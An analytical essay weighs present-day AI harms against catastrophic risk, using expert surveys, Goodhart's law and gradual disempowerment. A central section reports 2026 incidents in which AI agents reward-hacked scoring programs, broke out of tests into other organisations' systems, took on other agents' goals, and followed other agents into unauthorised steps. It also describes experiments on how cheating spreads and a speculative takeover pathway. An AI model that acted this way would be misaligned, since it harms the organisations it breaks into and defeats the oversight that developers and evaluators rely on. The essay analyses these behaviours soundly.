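With a world population of 8 billion, a harm that kills 10,000 people every year causes as many expected deaths as a 1 in 800,000 annual chance of extinction (10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000). If the probability of extinction is higher than that, it causes more expected deaths than the common harm.

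For smaller harms the break-even probability is lower still. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and if that happened every year, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 23 million would match that toll. Counting future generations would lower the figure again. However, the calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a wrongful debt or a lost job. It would leave out most of the documented harm from automated profiling unless someone decided how many ruined families are as bad as one death.

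A government also cannot use the comparison to decide where to spend its money, because that decision depends on how much each risk can be reduced. If a programme could prevent a tenth of the 10,000 deaths, it would save 1,000 lives a year. The same money spent on preventing extinction would have to reduce the yearly risk by 1 in 8 million to save as many lives on average, and nobody knows how to measure a reduction that small.

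The most serious objection to letting such sums decide is that the risk of extinction has not been measured. By the reasoning above, it would take about 2.4 million years without an extinction to rule out a risk of 1 in 800,000 a year. If the true risk were 1 in 80 million, the common harm would cause 100 times as many expected deaths as extinction, but no available evidence could distinguish that risk from 1 in 800,000. The small size of the number is less of a problem, because astronomers can estimate the tiny yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the earth by counting asteroids and dating craters.

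Another problem is that the same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. AI might help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If slowing AI down raised the risk of that outcome by more than 1 in 800,000 a year, the arithmetic would make slowing it down the deadlier choice. Anyone who lets one unmeasured possibility decide the question has to explain why the others do not count.

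Some people would therefore ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million, but they could then miss a large danger made up of many small ones. With that cut-off, they would ignore a thousand independent routes to extinction, each with a probability just below one in a million, even though the combined probability would be nearly one in 1,000.

These objections are strong against arguments that assume a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe, but much weaker against those that assume a 5% or 10% chance, because people routinely take precautions against risks that high. How strong the objections are depends largely on whether the higher estimates are credible.

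### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare the risks of AI. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

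The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated the severity of only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first for "business as usual", in which nobody adds further precautions, and then for a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions.

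The highest estimate was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking or the ability to copy itself. On average, the experts gave this a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by concentration of power at 18.0%.

The 21.5% figure covers harm from dangerous capabilities whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident, so it is not an estimate of the paperclip scenario alone. Misalignment had its own category, with a probability of about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic precautions. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some catastrophes twice.

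With precautions, the experts put only five of the 24 risks above 10%, but all 24 above 5%. Discrimination and unreliable systems were not among the five, so both fell between 5% and 10%, the same range as misalignment, and the forecasts don't settle which of the two accounts is better.

How could discrimination have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years? Much of the answer lies in the scale.

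| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

The scale also covered harms such as the loss of privacy and the collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Robodebt and the 737 MAX crashes would both be "severe", the level below, as would a disaster that killed 900,000 people.

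Slow harms can reach the threshold too. One expert thought that even with precautions it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years. Another expert gave discrimination under business as usual a 70% chance of causing "substantial" harm, 30% "severe" harm and 0% catastrophe. The two experts may have differed only in how they added up much the same events.

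Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also compare their results with rules in other industries, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. The comparison is doubtful because they say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

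The study is still useful for comparing risks because it used the same scale for all of them. It also shows that many specialists see serious danger from both familiar and unfamiliar causes. But the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, and averages hide that disagreement. If a fifth of a panel answered 80% and everyone else answered 7%, the average would be 21.6%, even though nobody gave that estimate.

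### Why forecasting tournaments gave lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments have produced far smaller probabilities. The best known is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the higher estimate and 2,000 times the lower.

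Most of this gap may come from the studies' different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's. If a disaster ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, moving from one million deaths to 800 million would reduce the Delphi study's 21.5% to about 0.03%, well inside the tournament's range. If it is about a third as likely, the result would be 0.8%, which is still above the range. This is only a rough check, because the Delphi experts could also rate an outcome "catastrophic" if it caused no deaths.

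The results also depend on how the researchers summarised the answers. The tournament reported medians, which a few very worried people barely affect, while the Delphi study reported averages. In the example of the divided panel, the average was 21.6% but the median was 7%.

The two groups also differed. Some Delphi participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues. Participants also rated only their own specialities, which may seem especially dangerous to the people who study them. Within the tournament, where everyone used the same definitions, the specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. So experts and forecasters do disagree, but by much less than a comparison of the two studies suggests.

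Unlike most AI experts, superforecasters have shown that they can predict events, which is arguably a reason to trust them. However, their record comes mainly from questions about reasonably common events. It takes about 300 settled questions to distinguish events that happen 1% of the time from events that hardly ever happen, and no one has a record that long for technological catastrophes.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI progress

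In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
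| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three hours | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median): AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

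Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, but he also reports his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving one of the famous mathematical problems by the end of 2027. Most of the five misses followed from one mistake, expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down, so they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than five independent errors would be.

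These errors matter for forecasts of harm. The probability of an AI catastrophe by some date is the probability that sufficiently capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the probability that it would cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who puts the first at 5% and the second at 1% gets an overall risk of 0.05%. If capable AI turns out to be almost certain, the overall risk rises to about 1%, or 20 times as much. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its low estimates for 2030 may well have been based partly on forecasters expecting slow progress, and it would be worth checking how much before citing them now.

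Scores on mathematics tests are not evidence about the second probability, because they don't show whether an AI would seek resources or whether people could stop it. A forecaster who thinks capable AI would almost certainly remain under control can admit to having been wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics and still expect no catastrophe. Similarly, company leaders' good record of predicting the speed of progress does not make them reliable judges of its dangers.

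Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt technology slowly. Harms from automated decisions should depend more on how many offices use the software than on how good the best laboratory model is, so surprising AI progress in mathematics gives little reason to raise a forecast of wrongful benefit refusals. It gives more reason to raise a forecast of harm from agents that can hack, because they can act even if no one has adopted them.

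Better forecasters may soon be available, since AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. It is unknown how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary questions. Alexander's list of unsolved problems includes conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Governments would need such forecasts to judge whether a law would make an AI catastrophe less likely. An AI forecaster would also face the same shortage of past catastrophes to learn from. It could build a record sooner on smaller questions with clear answers, such as whether another agent will break out of a test within the next year.

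## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

Several AI agents have already broken out of tests, so forecasters can sensibly ask when the next one will. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to pass a hacking benchmark. Anthropic then disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs (*Incident Report*).

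Unlike a welfare score or a robot arm, these agents could look for ways round an obstacle. The two accounts of AI harm differ most over this kind of behaviour, so the incidents are a test of both.

### Why the agents cheated

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's August account of the break-in, names reward hacking as a primary cause. The scoring program used in training often checks only the result, so training strengthens any shortcut that scores well.

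OpenAI found signs of this in its own training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. Fortune (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, could not confidently assess the abilities of one of the two models involved because it tried to cheat so often. Reward hacking also happens in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes a collection of more than 3,000 examples, ranging from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars.

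The agents were also very persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. These tasks come much closer than the Riemann proof to testing how a capable agent behaves when it cannot finish its task by permitted means.

An agent trained on results might not give up on a task it can't solve honestly, because cheating can earn more than stopping. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. A cheat that succeeds one time in 50 then earns 0.02 points on average, while stopping earns 0. If an honest report that the task looked impossible earned 0.1 points, stopping to report would earn five times as much as the cheat. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards such reports. But the right reward is hard to choose. At 0.1 points, an agent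 would score higher by giving up on a task it had a 5% chance of solving honestly, and it would still score higher by cheating whenever a cheat worked more than one time in ten.

Some of the agents that AISI tested misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so seemingly impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. Most of OpenAI's agents also kept working after they had the right answer, which did not improve their scores. They had cheated to get the answer and wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got it. Like Bostrom's machine recounting its paperclips, they were not sure they had succeeded.

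METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' motives. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or access that the whole group could use. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. The inquiry covered only about a week of activity and, under an agreement with OpenAI, excluded the company's safeguards, so it cannot show how careless OpenAI was.

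Agents also adopted one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering information and gaining access that might help the group. One agent recognised that a step was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent told it to.

OpenAI's staff missed chances to intervene. One team noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

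### Experiments on cheating that spreads

A single incident cannot show whether agents influence one another or react the same way to the same hard tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) distinguished between these explanations in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which usually showed whether each program had been accepted or rejected.

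| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The figures come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between them mean little, but the last figure is 13 times the first. A developer who tested this model only on its own would badly underestimate how often it might cheat in a team.

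Approval itself made agents more likely to cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and did not read that sentence. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, although the instructions said otherwise. They probably also learned a method from the record, since most copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

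Cheating carried over to new problems, but much less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours but no verdicts on it, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

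Warnings worked much better before anyone had approved the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the cheat was recorded as accepted.

The results are unusually clear because Vaid changed one feature at a time and fixed the analysis in advance. Their main weakness is that they cover only a small part of real work, since every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat, so a capable model does not necessarily copy its teammates. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

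### Accident, negligence or paperclips

The Foundation for American Innovation regards the break-in as a normal accident and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote a program to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it spread out of control. It reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Within five weeks, officials announced the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. The foundation argues that people should welcome such failures when they do little damage and have clear causes, because they give institutions time to prepare for deliberate attacks.

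This is good advice, but it only partly explains the break-in. Many agents interacted in ways nobody had planned, as in Perrow's theory, but the coupling was not tight, since OpenAI had about six weeks between the first signs in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. The worm is an imperfect comparison too, because it copied itself blindly, whereas the agents tried something new when one approach failed.

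The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames negligence. Millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems, but OpenAI removed restrictions and released many agents into a poorly isolated environment. Newport likens this to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on a motorway and hoping that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks OpenAI took the risk because it believes it is racing to build superintelligence, which he thinks still requires many inventions. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from companies that behave like this.

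The missed warnings support Newport's emphasis on human decisions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also stresses them. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Courts may eventually consider the role of human decisions too. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation, Axios reported.

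But a race for superintelligence cannot explain the British incident, because AISI tests other organisations' models and does not build its own. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared in several developers' models, even though preventing it would be worth billions of dollars to the companies. Negligence explains why the agents were able to do damage, but not what they were trying to achieve.

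Anthropic changed its mind on a similar question. In July it described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had internet access by mistake and appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real. Anthropic still found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

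Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten post written within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, presents the break-in as a small instance of what the paperclip scenario describes. Alexander accepts that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards. People also said that the AI was only doing what it was told, but the same is true of the machine in the paperclip scenario.

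Alexander adds that *AI 2027* had predicted this kind of behaviour. It forecast that training on long tasks, the change that Salib and Goldstein also identified, would give models goals based on success at the task. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded unintended methods, which supports that prediction.

Other findings fit the paperclip story less well. Bostrom's machine protects its goal from any change, but OpenAI's agents readily took on the goals of agents they knew nothing about. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others, according to Greenblatt. A single-minded maximiser would not behave this way, but a bad goal that passes easily from one agent to another could still do a lot of damage.

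### What each idea would have predicted

It is useful to ask which features of the break-in a believer in each idea would have expected beforehand, because everyone can explain it now that it has happened.

| Feature | Normal accident | Negligence | Paperclip scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs did not reach those responsible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents kept looking for ways round obstacles | No | No | Yes |
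| Agents sought access useful for many ends | No | No | Yes |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Partly | No | No |
| Some agents refused to join in | No | No | No |
| The damage was limited | Partly | Yes | Only while agents are weak |

The agents' search for broadly useful access is the best evidence here for the resource-capture account, because instrumental convergence predicts it. However, gaining access is also how anyone makes progress in a hacking test, so the agents may have been repeating what had worked in training, without reasoning about what would help with other goals. It would be much stronger evidence if an agent tried to acquire computers or money while translating a novel.

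OpenAI reports that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. This fits Newport's reading well. But on the more careful versions of the paperclip argument, agents with no realistic chance of overpowering everyone else would also do little harm, so the small scale of the harm does not show which view is right. A better test would be whether the damage grows as agents become more capable while precautions stay the same.

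Some agents saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and declined to take part, which none of the three ideas would have led anyone to expect. Agents built on the same few models reached opposite decisions, so small differences in what each had read or tried may have mattered a great deal. Vaid's experiments, in which a single line in the record changed what many agents did, make this more plausible.

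### Whether worse will follow

Ajeya Cotra, an investigator in the METR and Redwood inquiry, gave the most alarming interpretation. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra judged that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those hacks typically involved one agent that altered a test or found an answer it was not supposed to see, while this incident involved more than 1,000 agents working together on projects that outlasted many of them.

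Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. More capable models might then join them as the company handed over more of its work, and governments might come to depend on the same systems. In late August, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but did not predict a takeover by then.

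Cotra's "more than half of the way" is a judgement, because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. It combines the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious their goals are and how much they deceive people, and these need not all increase together. Two points six months apart are also a weak basis for a trend. The evidence on deception is the least alarming part, since the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. Cotra replies that they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. If so, what the agents happened to be aiming at protected people more than any limit on their abilities did.

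Cotra also fears that later agents will hide their tracks better. There may never be a clearer warning, so it would be unwise to test the forecast by waiting. Evaluators could instead use a copy of a company's network, sealed off from real systems, to test whether agents can take the first step.

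## Whether the two kinds of harm share a cause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score, and Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie because of a risk score. In each case a number stood in for something people wanted, such as honest work or less fraud. Profiling scandals and the paperclip scenario may therefore come from the same mistake, pursuing a proxy objective too hard. Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, suggests that the problems of today's economy and those of a future AI may be "really the same". If so, precautions against one kind of harm should also help against the other.

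### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a paper on EU law and recommender systems, also quotes Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a university rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish, for example, that number becomes a worse guide to the quality of their work.

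*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Some involve interference, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Two others, called regressional and extremal, can occur even when nobody tampers with the proxy.

In the regressional form, selection favours measurement error. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves around zero. The expected true value of a case is then

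score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error),

where variance measures how widely something varies. If the two variances are equal, a case that scores 4 above average is expected to be only 2 above average in truth, and the other 2 is luck. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height does help, but a team of the tallest candidates will play less well than the general trend suggests. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this by scaling the scores down.

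In this model, harder selection still helps, because a case that scores 8 is expected to be 4 above average. The result changes if enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values. A huge score is then almost always due to error, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that the expected true value falls back to average as the score rises, though never below average as long as the error is unrelated to the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm.

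In the extremal form, strong optimisation reaches conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal at all. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk, so his height was no guide to how well he would have played basketball. A similar failure happens when a proxy omits something that competes for resources with what it measures. Suppose people have 100 fields and value any arrangement of them at the number used for paperclip factories multiplied by the number used for food.

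| Fields for paperclips | Fields for food | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Beyond 50 fields, every extra paperclip factory makes people worse off, but someone who had seen only the first two rows would conclude that more paperclips are always better. Scaling the scores down would not help here, because the error is not noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete proxy drives overall value arbitrarily low. It also shows that people can do better if they can update the proxy along the way. In the example, they could change the target at 50 fields, but Bostrom's machine would resist the change, which is partly why it is dangerous.

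### Which form fits which harm

The paperclip scenario is an extremal failure. Among the profiling cases, face recognition is the clearest regressional failure, because a search for the most similar face among millions tends to find the most misleading chance resemblance. The usual remedy is a second measurement whose errors are independent of the first's, which the line-up in Robert Williams's case did not provide.

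Rotterdam's ranking partly fits the explanation that the two harms share a cause. The city called in the people with the highest scores, so it called in too many whose scores were high by mistake. But the model's training labels mixed fraud with honest errors, so the model would have been a poor guide to dishonesty even if the city had picked people at random.

Robodebt fits badly with the idea that both kinds of harm come from optimisation. Its formula gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings from the first letter, before anyone had put any optimisation pressure on it. If the agency had sent a tenth as many letters, it would have harmed roughly a tenth as many people, but their debts would have been just as wrong. By contrast, a paperclip machine that stopped at 50 fields would have done people a lot of good. A limit on optimisation is therefore a useful precaution against the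 paperclip machine, but it hardly helps someone whose income a formula has miscalculated and who needs a way to appeal.

The claim of a shared cause is more plausible when applied to the institution than to its software. An agency that measures its success by confirmed cases can raise the figure by reversing the burden of proof, even though its decisions get worse. Similarly, a teacher can raise students' marks by altering them, without the students learning more. Reward hacking by AI agents follows the same pattern. In each case, a proxy improves without the goal it stands for improving, but the cases differ in who pursues the proxy, how hard they pursue it, and whether anyone can make them stop.

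It also isn't clear how much Goodhart's law reveals about extinction. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that real errors seldom behave like independent noise. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of smiling dummies. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that earlier papers on the law did not ask which models would be informative about an extinction-level version of it. The table of fields shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is more optimistic, and describes regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid.

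### Companies as paperclip maximisers

In December 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross argued in a talk at a hacker congress in Leipzig, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, that the machines people fear already exist. Boing Boing (2017) summarised his argument as the claim that corporations are "slow AIs", built to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. On this view, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of their own businesses.

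The publisher Tim O'Reilly makes a similar argument about markets. As Loukides describes it in an essay on O'Reilly's company website, automated systems already run much of the economy, and they are most dangerous when they work properly, because they then maximise short-term shareholder returns and ignore everything else. Loukides adds that learning to control these systems is the best preparation for controlling future ones.

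*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* offers a plausible mechanism for this. It argues that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. A manager who ignores the share price may be replaced by someone who pursues it. Companies have also resisted correction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, although nobody at a tobacco company needed to want people to die. The resource-capture account predicts this kind of harm, which comes from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and here it happened without AI.

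However, a company depends on people who can refuse. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, officials can enforce the law and engineers can resign. They often don't, as the 737 MAX case shows, but the possibility limits what a company can attempt. Bostrom's machine would no longer depend on people once it could run its own factories.

The more people a harmful order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs the cooperation of 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If automation reduces the number to five, the chance falls to about 10%. In practice, people tend to follow their colleagues, so refusals are not independent, and a company can replace one objector. Still, the objection to Stross and O'Reilly gets weaker as companies automate more of their work. Loukides's hope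 has the same limit, because laws restrain companies that need courts, banks and customers, but might not restrain machines that need none of these.

### Small harms that accumulate

Several authors think ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe, so they reject the choice between present harms and a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the paperclip scenario a "decisive" risk, one that happens as an abrupt event on a huge scale. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

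The process begins when AI systems cause local damage, such as a false news story or a trading error. The damage spreads through connected systems, and separate kinds of damage then make one another worse. Eventually society cannot survive a shock that a healthy society would have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real documents from fakes. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot organise a response because nobody trusts them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

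There is evidence for the early steps. Governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against political opponents and civil society groups, and failures in power grids and automated trading spread. There is much less evidence that different kinds of damage combine in this way, and none that the result would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but neither it nor the computer failures of the year 2000 caused a collapse.

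A harm that reinforces itself also does not necessarily grow without limit. If 100 wrongful arrests lead to 50 more, those to 25 more, and so on, the total approaches 200. If each round were 90% as large as the last, the total would approach 1,000. The total grows without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. The argument for collapse therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test models of it.

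The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without real opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, although in that scenario their resistance only leads to more surveillance. But the profiling scandals support his general point. Courts ruled against Robodebt, the Dutch government resigned, and Amsterdam abandoned its model. These corrections came late, but they stopped the damage from building up. Jedlička does not find this entirely reassuring, because resistance to AI could itself lead to serious social conflict.

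### When nobody is responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms from AI by asking who built the technology, what they expected and what they intended.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators contribute and none is mainly accountable |
| Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but not a harmful one |
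| Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw the harm and accepted it as a side effect |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals use AI to do harm on purpose |
| State weaponisation | Governments use AI in war or law enforcement |

Bostrom's programmers and the builders of the Dutch benefits model would arguably both belong under "worse than expected". The classification sorts harms by accountability, so placing these two together does not mean that they have the same mechanism. It is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the classification leaves out how many people help to cause a catastrophe.

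Critch and Russell come closest to connecting profiling with human extinction in two fictional stories about diffused responsibility. In one, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some start to steal. Police use the same algorithm and arrest more unemployed people, and the resulting data seem to confirm its predictions.

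The other story is about everyone losing power. It has four steps:

1. Companies adopt AI because it helps them.
2. Competition pushes them to hand over more control, and automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down.
4. The automated companies form a "production web" that supplies all its own needs. It no longer has any reason to serve people, and it eventually uses up the farmland, water and air they need.

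The profiling story resembles real events, and researchers could measure each of its links. For the production web, the evidence mainly supports the first step and, in some industries, the second. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares. People reversed the damage, so the crash is evidence that a group of systems can do harm that none of their makers planned, but not that people would lose control of them.

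The argument from the first story to the second is also weaker than it looks. The profiling algorithm shuts some people out of work and leaves others in charge, and nothing in that process produces an economy that can run without people. In both stories nobody is responsible and the harm reinforces itself, but a society could easily have the first problem without coming close to the second.

### Gradual loss of human influence

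In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain more fully how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems cannot function without human work, though AI could change that.

| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could change this | Evidence |
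|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce goods and spend their wages on them | Income goes to the owners of machines or to the machines' own operations | Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the change had not begun in these data |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another | A hostile chatbot personality called Sydney spread from news stories into training data, and later models readily imitate it |
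| State | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI profits pay for the government, and AI runs its offices and security forces | States that live on oil income tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less |

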